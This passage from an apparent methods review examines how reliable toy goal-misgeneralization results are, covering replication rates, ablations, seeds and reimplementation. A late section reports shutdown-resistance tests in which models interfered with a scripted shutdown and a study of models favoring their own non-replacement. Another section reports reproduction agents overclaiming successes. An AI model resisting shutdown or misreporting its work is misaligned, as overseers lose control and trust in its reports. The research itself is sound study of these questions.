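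The more recent *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 prominent papers with public code from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), then dropped 14 because of missing files, heavy computing requirements or closed models. Five people separately reran the experiments in the other 36, which contained 1,463 scores. The reruns matched 70.3% of the published scores and disagreed with 12.5%. Missing files or broken code blocked another 12.7%, and the remaining 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted access. About 15% of the scores that people could rerun did not match.

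What counts as a match depends on how noisy the result is. Wang and colleagues accepted a published score if it lay within a distance $r$ of the average of the five reruns, where

$$r=\max\left(2.78\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}},\ 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average and $s$ is the standard deviation of the reruns. The first term is about three standard deviations. If the reruns average 80, a published score of 90 is a mismatch when the standard deviation is 1 but a match when it is 5. The rule is sensible for checking whether a score is compatible with the code, but an unstable result can pass easily. Of the 1,029 matching scores, 328 had reruns that differed from one another by more than 10% of the published value.

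*PaperDoctor* (2026) reports a far lower match rate for prominent ICML papers. Its AI agents ran 132 of 167 planned experiments, and only 19 of those they ran (14%) matched the published number. In the other study, about 85% of the scores that people could rerun matched. The papers were of similar standing, so much of the gap probably comes from using AI agents instead of people and from differences in what counted as a match. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an AI replicator that failed on several papers whose results its developers trust, so a failed replication is not enough to establish that the original result was an artifact.

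*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 cases, from 72 papers, where the code differed in an important way from the method described. It found 50 of them in 171 reports from people who had tried to reproduce a paper, and the other 42 in complaints users had posted alongside the code. In 55% of the cases, the code did something different from what the paper described. In the rest, either the paper or the code left out a step.

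This collection can't provide a rate, because one report may contain several mismatches and many mismatches go unnoticed. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also excluded bugs, adjustable default settings and routine engineering details. The typing error in HazardWorld is a bug, so it wouldn't count, and some of PPO's code-level optimizations might not count either.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers, but not their code, and found an average of 4.66 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated table entries. People confirmed 83.2% of a sample of 316 flagged mistakes. In a separate test, the checker caught 60% of the errors that the researchers had planted. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one flagged mistake that could change a result or mislead a reader. More than half of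 the flagged mistakes were in mathematics, and a wrong formula in a paper doesn't affect an agent trained with correct code. Checking only the paper can also miss coding errors, because they may leave no visible mistake in it.

Given these figures, it would not be surprising if a substantial minority of toy alignment results changed on re-examination, but the figures don't support a more precise estimate. Most of them concern whether a reported number can be reproduced, not which goal an agent learned, and they mostly cover other kinds of machine learning. The DDPG replication, in which two of three conclusions became ties, is closer in subject, but it also measured scores rather than learned goals.

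### What happens to existence, direction and cause claims

None of the five re-examinations overturned an existence claim. Such a claim holds even if researchers coaxed the behavior or got a lucky seed, since the agent still did it. A more serious threat is that researchers mislabel a capability failure, as probably happened with the decision tree in DistShift.

However, the existence claim supports only modest conclusions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accepts that goal misgeneralization can occur when the test data differ greatly from the training data, but finds that these examples provide no evidence about more realistic settings. It adds that the examples conclusively show only how the system behaves, not what it represents internally.

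The two examples that arose without deliberate effort are the best answer to the point about realism, but one of them is doubtful. OpenAI had told the people who rated InstructGPT's answers during training to put helpfulness first. They might have scored the grocery store answer highly, in which case the reward was at fault and the model had learned what it was trained to do. Shah and colleagues asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that some raters would have scored such answers highly and others wouldn't. The other example, the sphere-following agent, had a correct reward, but it went wrong only after an experimenter replaced its expert partner.

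Claims about the direction of a preference are much more likely to change on re-examination. The preference for colour depended on the test line and the seed, and the preference for the dish over the cheese depended on how many layers of the input showed the dish. However, the preference for the corner persisted after a thorough rebuild.

One possible reason is that some goals are much easier to learn than the alternatives, while others are only slightly easier. The preference for the corner in the rebuilt maze lasted until about 10% of training levels contradicted it, while about 1% was enough to overcome the preference for the dish. A preference that persists despite many contrary training levels should also survive small changes to the code, but such changes could reverse a preference between goals that are about equally easy to learn. If so, the share of contrary levels needed to remove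 a preference would be an easy first estimate of how far to trust a direction claim.

Nobody seems to have tested this idea. CoinRun would be a good place to start, because moving the coin in only 2% of levels made a large difference. By this reasoning, the CoinRun result should be more fragile than the corner result. Researchers have retrained the CoinRun agent, but they kept the original training procedure, so their work doesn't settle the question.

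Claims about causes have a mixed record. The claim that a fixed coin or cheese position contributes to the failure is based on interventions, and it held in both the original experiments and the rebuild. The effect size did not carry over, as the gap between 2% and 10% shows.

Explanations of why a network prefers one feature have held up less well. The idea that agents follow colour because it is easier to detect than shape doesn't fit the agents trained on crosses. The colour-channel explanation is better supported, but it leaves much of the variation between agents unexplained.

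Finding an artifact also produces a new causal claim, such as "the background textures made more agents rely on green". *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* similarly says that isolating why a result fails to appear can be a finding too. The new claim needs the same scrutiny as the old one, since the effect of the textures might depend on the network or the maze.

### If an arbitrary detail chooses the goal

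A defender of these experiments could accept all of this and still argue that it makes the results more worrying. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on why an agent learned the wrong goal, so an agent that chases green objects because of a background texture still meets it.

Designers are arguably worse off if a network's preference depends on a texture or a random seed. They could plan for a network that always preferred colour, for example by varying the goal's colour in training, but a preference that changes when they retrain the same network is harder to plan for. Ramanauskas and Şimşek interpreted their own results similarly. They didn't present the colour channels as a reason to dismiss goal misgeneralization, and they expect researchers to find examples of it in larger models.

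The defence works for most existence claims, but using it means conceding the direction claims. If the texture determined the goal, the experiment shows only what happens with that texture. Someone with a different environment, network or seed can't use it to predict which goal their own system will learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek accept this too, warning that an explanation of a model's behaviour may hold for one trained copy and fail after retraining.

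The defence also applies only to details that affect what the agent learns. If HazardWorld's faulty counter marked an obedient agent as disobedient, that agent hasn't misgeneralized.

Whether anyone can predict an agent's goal is partly an empirical question, and Brown and Young have made some progress on it. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a handful of numbers that represent how much the agent values each feature. It then simulates training by adjusting those numbers to increase

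$$J=\Pi(g)+\tau\,h(\Pi(g))$$

where $\Pi(g)$ is the predicted probability that the agent reaches its goal $g$ before time runs out. The function $h$ is largest when success and failure are equally likely, so the weight $\tau$ allows for agents that don't pursue their goals perfectly. After the simulated training, the numbers predict which of two unfamiliar objects the real agent will take.

The method offers a simple explanation for why agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value crosses so little. Their attraction to red already led them to the new goal most of the time, so valuing crosses more would have gained them little. The method's predictions were accurate overall, even for kinds of training sequence that Brown and Young had not used to fit it.

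So the goals in their mazes follow a pattern that someone can learn and use, which is a stronger claim than the defence makes. But the fitted numbers come from one maze design, one network and one set of PPO settings. A useful next test would be to make the floor black, retrain the agents and see whether the old numbers still predict their choices. If they don't, the model should include floor colour, and the claim should probably mention it too.

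## Ablations, control environments and random seeds

Making the floor black and retraining the agents would be an ablation, a change to one component that tests whether the result depends on it. An experimenter with the original code can run many such tests without rebuilding anything. The hard parts are choosing which changes to make and telling a real effect from the ordinary differences between training runs.

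### Finding the details that could matter

A good first step is to list every setting in the environment, observation pipeline, training algorithm and evaluation that could produce an implementation artifact. It helps to write down a guess about each setting's effect before seeing any results, because almost any difference can look important afterwards.

Looking at the agent's input can shorten the list. The network usually doesn't receive the picture on the experimenter's screen, because the code may shrink it, rescale its colours or stack several frames. The experimenter should save the numbers just before they enter the network and display them one colour channel at a time. Pictures of the shrunken mazes in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* show how a line can vanish.

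A program can automate part of this check by drawing the same level with and without the goal object and subtracting one image from the other. If the images are identical, the agent can't see the object in that level, and if only one or two pixels differ, it can't see the object's shape. The comparison requires no training, so it can cover thousands of levels.

### One change at a time, or several

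*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two common kinds of ablation. "Leave-one-out" removes one component at a time from the full system, while "add-one-in" starts from a basic version and adds components in turn.

Leave-one-out ablations can miss causes when each is sufficient on its own. Suppose agents go to the corner because they can't see the cheese, and either a busy background or a small picture is enough to hide it. When both are present, fixing only one changes nothing because the other still hides the cheese. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

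A factorial design avoids this by testing combinations. With two details and two settings for each, there are four combinations, or cells. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, measures the interaction between two details as

$$I=M_{11}-M_{10}-M_{01}+M_{00}$$

where $M$ is the result in each cell and the subscripts give the settings of the two details. If $I$ is zero, the effect of changing both details is the sum of their separate effects.

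In the colour and shape maze, line colour interacted with background. Agents responded very differently to red and green test lines on textured backgrounds, but similarly on black ones. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this pattern and show the percentage of agents that prefer the yellow gem.

| Background | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|
| Textured | 90 | 50 |
| Black | 72 | 70 |

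Here $I=70-72-50+90=38$ points. An experimenter who starts with textures and a red line, and changes one detail at a time, never tests both changes together. A green line lowers the figure by 40 points and a black background lowers it by 18, so she expects 32% with both changes, but the actual figure is 70%. She would also conclude that the line's colour matters a great deal, which is true only on textured backgrounds.

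The size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a change raises a preference from 50% to 90% on one background and from 90% to 98.8% on another. The effects are 40 and 8.8 percentage points, which looks like an interaction. But the odds rise about ninefold in both cases, from 1 to 9 and from 9 to about 82, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. Checking both scales is worthwhile when results are close to 0% or 100%.

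### What a factorial design costs

Details of the test are easy to vary, because the same trained agents can be tested on every combination. Changing a detail of training means training new agents. Five training details that differ among the colour and shape experiments are the floor colour, the penalty for each move, the learning rate, the network and the picture size. With two settings for each, a full factorial design has $2^5=32$ combinations.

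A half fraction uses 16 of them. The experimenter labels each detail's settings −1 and +1, and keeps only the cells where

$$x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5=+1$$

With ten seeds per cell, this takes 160 training runs. That comes to about 107 GPU hours at 40 minutes a run, as in the simplified maze, or 6,400 at 40 hours a run, as in the original maze. Larger images or networks would probably increase both figures.

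But in the cells that remain, $x_1x_2$ always equals $x_3x_4x_5$, so the experimenter can't tell an interaction between floor colour and move penalty from a three-way interaction among the learning rate, the network and the picture size. The average effect of each detail is likewise mixed up with the four-way interaction of the others. This is usually a reasonable risk, since complicated interactions tend to be small, but the experimenter can't confirm that from these cells alone.

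Changing one detail at a time would take only six cells and 60 runs, but each comparison would be between ten agents and ten. The half fraction compares 80 with 80, because every run is used to estimate the effect of every detail. If agents vary equally in all cells, the half fraction's standard errors are $\sqrt{8}\approx2.8$ times smaller. Matching that precision one detail at a time would take 80 seeds in each of the six cells, or 480 runs.

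*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a half fraction to test four additions to an AI agent that sets up scientific simulations. On the main set of tasks, a documentation search tool lowered the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three additions changed it by 0.011 or less. However, two of the additions relied on the same error checker, so turning one on partly duplicated the other. Picture size and network could overlap similarly in the maze, because a larger picture can require a network with more weights.

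### Ablations that can't answer the question

Even a carefully run ablation can fail to test a cause. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) studied agents trained with formal rules. One rule required the agent to reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever stepped on a certain square, visit a reset square later. The obvious test of whether the reset clause influenced training is to weaken it, retrain and compare the agents.

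Bacchiani proved that comparing an agent trained on a full rule with one trained on a weaker version can be uninformative. An agent that always obeys the full rule also obeys the weaker one, so it can earn the maximum reward under both. If the two training runs produce different agents, the difference may reflect only how the learner chose among policies that earn equal reward.

Underspecified environments have many ties, where different behaviours earn about the same reward. Suppose an experimenter removes a small penalty and the agents switch from going to the corner to going to the cheese. If this happens across enough seeds, it is evidence that the penalty broke the tie, but not that it taught the agents to prefer corners.

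Bacchiani's own agents moved through a small grid where two routes to the goal were equally short and earned the same task reward, but only one crossed the square that made a reset necessary. Some agents received a single reward at the end for obeying the rule, while others also received rewards for progress. The two schemes provably have the same best policies, yet agents with only a final reward tended to avoid the reset clause more than comparable agents did, and those with progress rewards tended to avoid it less. The agents used tables of values, so a neural network's inductive bias can't explain the difference.

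An experimenter who finds no effect also needs a positive control, a test in which the method should detect an effect if it works. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with a rule that required visiting a particular square and 50 with a rule that forbade it. Every agent learned its rule, and the measured difference between the groups was 0.618, compared with a chance threshold of 0.026. In the maze, a positive control could be a group of agents trained with the cheese in random places. If the evaluation can't distinguish these agents from corner-seeking ones, the experimenter can't use it to show that another change had no effect.

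### Control environments

A control environment changes the test so that rival explanations predict different behavior. Most of the controls below require no new training.

| Control | Rival explanation it can remove |
|---|---|
| Invisible target | The agent reaches the object by accident on its way somewhere else |
| Random policy | The task is so easy that aimless movement succeeds |
| Scripted policy | A simple habit, such as running right, does just as well |
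| Swapped colours | The agent responds to a particular colour, not to the object |
| Moved or permeable walls | The agent is heading for a wall that happens to be near the goal |
| Longer training | The agent simply hasn't finished learning |

Comparing trained agents with a single control may not be enough to show what they learned. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects in the simplified maze invisible, some trained agents still reached an object in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. These agents had probably learned an efficient way to search a maze. An experimenter who compared them only with a random policy might have concluded that they recognized their target.

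A script is most useful when it represents the simplest plausible alternative explanation of the trained agent's behavior. For CoinRun, a script that runs right is a good choice. In the corner maze, a script could head up and right, then explore nearby squares. If it collected as much moved cheese as the trained agent, the agent's successes wouldn't be evidence that it responded to cheese.

Colour swaps should go in both directions, because one colour may be more visible than the other. If agents trained on yellow and tested on red behave differently from agents trained on red and tested on yellow, the experimenter can't describe the result simply as a preference for colour or shape.

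Moving a wall can separate a landmark from the goal beside it, as the permeable wall did in CoinRun. But an altered wall, like an invisible object, can produce images unlike any in training. If the agent then gets stuck, the unfamiliar images may be the cause. Testing whether the agent can still reach the goal in its usual place with the altered wall present would help rule this out.

An agent that hasn't finished training can look misaligned. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, one environment contains whisky that makes the agent's later moves unreliable, so the best policy avoids it. Bacchiani found that only 27 of 50 agents trained on the ordinary reward reliably reached the gold without touching the whisky. Longer training fixed the problem. Without that check, someone might have reported that reinforcement learning itself leads agents to seek the whisky.

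### How many seeds are enough

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed an anecdote. It lists several sources of variation between runs, including the initial weights, the agent's exploration and the hardware. One seed often controls more than one of these. In the colour and shape maze, the seed set both the initial weights and the training levels, so the results can't show which of them made an agent unusual. Crossing ten weight seeds with ten level seeds would help separate the two, but it would take 100 runs.

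Suppose a fraction $p$ of training runs produce an agent with an unusual goal. One run produces an ordinary agent with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all do so with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one unusual agent is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^n$$

Outliers in the maze occurred in roughly 1 run in 500. At that rate, ten seeds would catch one only 2% of the time. For a 95% chance, the experimenter needs

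$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/500)}\approx1{,}500$$

runs. That is about 1,000 GPU hours in the simplified maze and 60,000 in the original. If the true rate were 1 in 90, about 270 runs would be enough, but if it were 1 in 20,000, the experimenter would need about 60,000.

If all ten agents go to the corner, up to 26% of agents trained the same way could still do something else, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the same formula. Solving $(1-p)^{10}=0.05$ gives $p\approx0.26$, the highest exception rate at which all ten would still agree 5% of the time. Ten agreeing seeds are therefore good evidence that agents usually go to the corner, but not that they always do. With 100 agreeing seeds, the limit falls to about 3%.

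Testing each agent on more levels doesn't solve this. Suppose half of all agents take the gem in 80% of levels and the other half take it in 20%. With $n$ agents and $m$ test levels each, the standard error of the average is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{n}+\frac{0.16}{nm}}$$

The first term comes from differences between agents and the second from chance differences between levels. Ten agents tested on 1,000 levels each give a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. Testing each agent on 10,000 levels barely changes the standard error, but training 40 agents cuts it to 4.7 points.

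Having everyone use the same fixed seeds doesn't help either. As Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, this doesn't show whether the result would hold with different seeds.

### Averages and intervals

To compare algorithms fairly across many games, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. An ordinary mean can depend heavily on one enormous score, while a median can stay the same even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games.

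For learned goals, however, the interquartile mean can hide the agents that matter most. Suppose eight agents take the gem in 10%, 78%, 79%, 80%, 81%, 82%, 83% and 84% of levels. The ordinary mean is 72.1%. The interquartile mean is 80.5% because it uses only the middle four results, which leaves out the agent that nearly always avoids the gem. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the fraction of runs above each possible score. That would suit learned goals better because the plot would still show the outlier.

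They recommend bootstrap intervals to show uncertainty. To build one from ten results, a program draws ten results at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. With several games, it resamples each game's results separately, which makes the bootstrap "stratified".

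Agarwal and colleagues tested these intervals with 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games. Intervals based on about ten runs were reliable, but those based on three were too narrow. However, ten runs per game provide 260 scores across the 26 games, compared with only ten from a single maze. Patterson and colleagues warn that, to give tight intervals, bootstrap methods generally need more data than Student's t, a standard method that makes stronger assumptions about how the results vary.

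The bootstrap also fails when every agent makes the same choice. If all ten go to the corner, every resample contains ten corner-seeking agents and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though, by the calculation above, the exception rate could be as high as 26%. An exact binomial interval works better for counts of agents.

A confidence interval can't correct for a biased choice of what to report. In the Atari comparison, CURL had appeared better than another algorithm, DER, when CURL's developers evaluated it by maximum scores instead of scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. Reporting results from the point in training when an agent's misgeneralization looks clearest would create a similar bias.

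### The dispute over shutdown instructions

In tests of language models, the written instructions are part of the environment, so an ablation can consist of changing a single sentence. A dispute that began in 2025 shows how much one sentence can affect the results. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes tests in which some models interfered with a scripted shutdown so that they could continue working through a short series of maths problems, even when they were told to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o4-mini did this in 23.4% of 1,000 runs that included that instruction.

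Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were unclear because they told the model to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but didn't say which mattered more. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, up from 84%. Two OpenAI models complied in all 500 of theirs. Compliance stayed at 100% when the instructions added that the model would be wiped and replaced.

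Changing the instruction removed an ambiguity, but it also gave a more forceful order, which even a model with some tendency to preserve itself might obey. DeepMind's other control is more informative. The researchers asked the models to allow a shutdown after they had finished the problems, and all of them complied every time. This is good evidence that the models weren't pursuing survival for its own sake in this test. But because the models had no task left to finish, this control can't distinguish confusion about priorities from a strong tendency to complete tasks.

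The two sides agree more than they appear to. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behavior to a drive to complete tasks, not a survival drive, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. But Palisade found that giving shutdown priority didn't eliminate resistance in every model.

Researchers still disagree about what a task-completion drive means. Theorists of instrumental convergence argue that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to avoid shutdown whatever they are trying to do. On that view, a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems is an early example of this tendency, and the clearer instruction merely outweighs its reason to resist. The opposing view is that a tendency that a plain instruction can override is much easier for developers to manage than a goal that the model brings to every task.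 The DeepMind results favor the second view for this test, but they don't show that developers can anticipate every conflict that needs such an instruction.

BlueDot, an organization that teaches AI safety, published a small replication after a project sprint in December 2025. In it, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The difference between 15% and Palisade's 23.4% is at the edge of what chance would explain.

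Clearer instructions have not worked as well in every setting. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a version of the shutdown test with a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Any claim that clear instructions remove resistance therefore needs to specify the model, the wording and the setting.

Measured resistance also depends on how researchers count it. DeepMind counted any action other than immediately allowing the shutdown as non-compliance, while Palisade counted only successful interference. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), a study of whether language models follow instructions, warns that low compliance doesn't always mean refusal, because some smaller models in its tests lost track of the task. Researchers who count all non-compliance as resistance can therefore mistake a capability failure for an unwanted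 goal.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies. They rated self-preservation and goal misgeneralization each as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has significant limitations. These ratings are not probabilities, and they cover systems available up to mid-2025.

A later experiment used stronger controls. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. Thirteen models favored themselves in both roles in more than 40% of scenarios.

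A model that answered by tossing a coin would favor itself in both roles 25% of the time and argue against itself in both roles equally often. Migliarini and colleagues found that it was extremely rare for a model to argue against itself in both roles, so random answers can't explain the high rates.

They also asked models to judge the same figures as a neutral outsider. The models with the highest rates mostly departed from that neutral judgment when they played the current system. In this test, an explicit instruction to accept replacement greatly reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% for one version of the Qwen3-30B model, and from 33.2% to 3.2% for a version trained to reason at length.

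The neutral role helps rule out general caution about replacing software, but not role-playing. A model told that it is the current system may argue for that system because the role seems to call for it. One could test this by giving the model the role of a salesperson for the current system. If it defended the product as strongly as it had defended itself, a tendency towards self-preservation wouldn't be needed to explain the results.

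## Independent reimplementation and code audits

Ablations and control environments reuse most of the original code, including any unnoticed mistakes. To find those mistakes, someone has to reimplement the program independently or read the original code closely.

### Four things people call replication

Researchers use the word "replication" for at least four activities, and a result can pass one while failing another.

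| What the researcher does | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the released code | Missing files, or a result that needed a lucky seed | Errors in the code, which simply happen again |
| Reanalyses the released data | Wrong statistics or unreported exclusions | Errors made while producing the data |
| Rebuilds the experiment from the paper alone | Choices the paper leaves out, and bugs in the original | Which build is at fault when the two disagree |
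| Tests the idea in a new environment | How far the claim extends | Whether the original result was correct |

The builder of the faulty flag grid wrote `randrange(1)`, so her flag never moved during training, though her paper said it did. Anyone who reruns her code will also get agents that ignore the flag, and reanalysing her test results will confirm that the agents went to the top right corner. But a programmer who works from the paper will write code that moves the flag, get agents that walk to it, and wonder why the results differ. A test in a different game couldn't settle the matter, because the game itself might explain the difference.

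Rerunning the code is still a sensible first step because it takes little effort. Reanalysis is useful for checking decisions that researchers make after training, such as which test episodes to leave out.

Rebuilding an experiment tests the paper's description of the method as well as the result. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues that if nobody can get the result without the original code, the paper may not have captured what made the method work. It also warns that bugs in released code may favour the results. Someone rebuilding an experiment should list every detail she has to guess because the paper omits it, since the original result may be an artifact of how that detail was implemented.

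### Comparing two builds

If a reimplementation gives a different result from the original, either program could contain a mistake, or both could be correct and the agents may simply vary between runs.

It helps to compare the deterministic parts first. One can load the same level and send the same 10,000 actions to both environments, then compare the observations, rewards and episode endings at every step. The first mismatch shows where to look, and the test needs no training.

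Trained agents need statistics. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* sets out a procedure for this:

1. Give both builds the same settings.
2. Train five agents per build in each environment, and score each agent by its average over the last 100 training episodes.
3. Test each environment separately, since opposite differences can cancel out in an overall average.
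4. Calculate the probability that an agent from one build outscores an agent from the other.

To find this "probability of improvement" in one environment, the experimenter pairs every agent from build $X$ with every agent from build $Y$. Five agents per build make 25 pairs. A pair counts as one point if the agent from $X$ scores higher and half a point if the two tie, so

$$\text{probability of improvement}=\frac{\text{wins for }X+\tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

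With several environments, Hundal and colleagues average the results, then use bootstrap resampling to get a 95% interval. They call $X$ better if the estimate is above 0.5, the interval excludes 0.5, and the upper end of the interval is above 0.75. The last condition is meant to screen out differences too small to matter.

This invented example uses five runs per build. The score is the percentage of test levels in which a maze agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

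| Build | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 93 | 91 | 88 | 86 |
| Rebuild | 90 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 71 |

The first three original agents outscore all five rebuilt ones, which gives 15 points. The fourth outscores four of them, and the fifth outscores three and ties with one, which adds 7.5. The probability of improvement is therefore $22.5/25=0.90$. Resampling gives an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, so the original build meets all the conditions.

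Five runs per build are few for a bootstrap, so a permutation test is a useful second check. There are 252 ways to divide these ten scores into two groups of five, and 10 of them separate the groups at least this much, which gives p = 0.04. With five runs per build, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/252, or about 0.008. That is too large to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven or more environments, so a study with that many needs more runs per build.

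The experimenter then removes the differences between the builds one at a time. Suppose a line-by-line comparison shows the builds differ in their time limit, gradient clipping and colour scaling. She gives the rebuild the original's time limit, changes nothing else and trains five new agents, which score 95, 92, 89, 87 and 83. The probability of improvement falls to 0.60, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The time limit probably explains most of the gap, though a smaller difference could remain undetected with only five runs. She should also give the original build the rebuild's time limit and see whether its scores fall. If they don't, the time limit may matter only when combined with one of the other differences.

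The 0.75 threshold also has a weakness. The upper end of that second interval is about 0.9 even though there is no clear difference, because small samples produce wide intervals. The threshold is useful only when there are enough runs to narrow the interval.

The two builds in this example really do differ, yet agents in both go to the corner in at least 71% of levels. The rebuild supports the claim that agents prefer the corner, but it doesn't reproduce the original rate of about 91%.

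### Whether separate programmers make separate mistakes

Agreement between two implementations is reassuring only if their programmers were unlikely to make the same mistake. For safety-critical software, engineers proposed running several separately written programs at once and accepting the majority's answer, which works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs do fail independently.

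Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing it among themselves. Each program had to decide, from a set of radar points, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Programs that passed 200 random tests went on to a million more, and a 28th program supplied the correct answers. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same test is

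$$P_{\text{more}}=1-\prod_{i}(1-p_i)-\sum_{i}p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

Given the observed failure rates, this predicts about 126 such tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But about half of the faults involved two or more programs, including programs from different universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, rather than blaming the specification.

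Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used, and said that their result didn't make multiple software versions useless. Supporters of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

Independent reimplementations of a toy environment can share the same errors. Even toy environments have parts that are hard to get right, and two people building a maze could easily both make the common mistake of treating a timeout as a real end of the episode. Rebuilds may also share code. If both import the same PPO library, their agreement is no evidence that the library is correct. Two builders who follow the same paper will also both reproduce any flaw in the design it describes.

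### Rebuilds written by AI

AI coding agents make it easy to produce many versions of a program, but those versions also share mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more of them failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

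Nearly all of those shared failures probably come from one mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the programs, including some in each of the three languages, calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This looks like a geometry mistake, although Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification.

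Taking a majority vote still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 131.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure dropped below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the wording of the prompt. A second AI-written rebuild is therefore more likely to avoid repeating the first one's errors if it uses a different model, not just a different prompt.

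A model may also have seen the original code in its training data, so its reimplementation may not be based on the paper alone, even if nobody gives it the code.

### How well agents reproduce papers, and what it costs

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) tested four AI agents on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Each agent had one attempt to reproduce a preselected result from each paper, within a preset tolerance and computing limit. When the original researchers had released code, data and trained weights, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code.

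These figures probably understate what agents can do now, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. They also note that recent models have effectively saturated an older benchmark that only requires agents to rerun working code.

A reproduction attempt cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. Without released code, 13 of 132 attempts succeeded. If those attempts cost the average amount, each success cost about $124, far less than paying a researcher for several days.

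Training on a toy maze could cost more than programming it. At the study's price of $2 per GPU hour, and treating all GPUs alike, ten seeds of the simplified colour and shape maze would cost about $13, while ten of the original 40-hour runs would cost about $800. Neither set of runs would be worth paying for if the maze were implemented incorrectly.

Checking the agents' work is now a large part of the job. The agents claimed success in 128 runs, but a separate AI grader reading their logs found only 73 successes across all runs. Agents both overcounted and undercounted, with one claiming 43 successes when the grader found 10, and another claiming 19 when the grader found 27. Their most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but did not reach the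 target result. Nobody knows how many of those 76 reflect an error in the paper, because no person reproduced the results on the same computers.

In a larger effort, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited volunteers to use their coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference between 15 July and 2 August, with an automated judge to assess the results. According to Abid's summary in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers were fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

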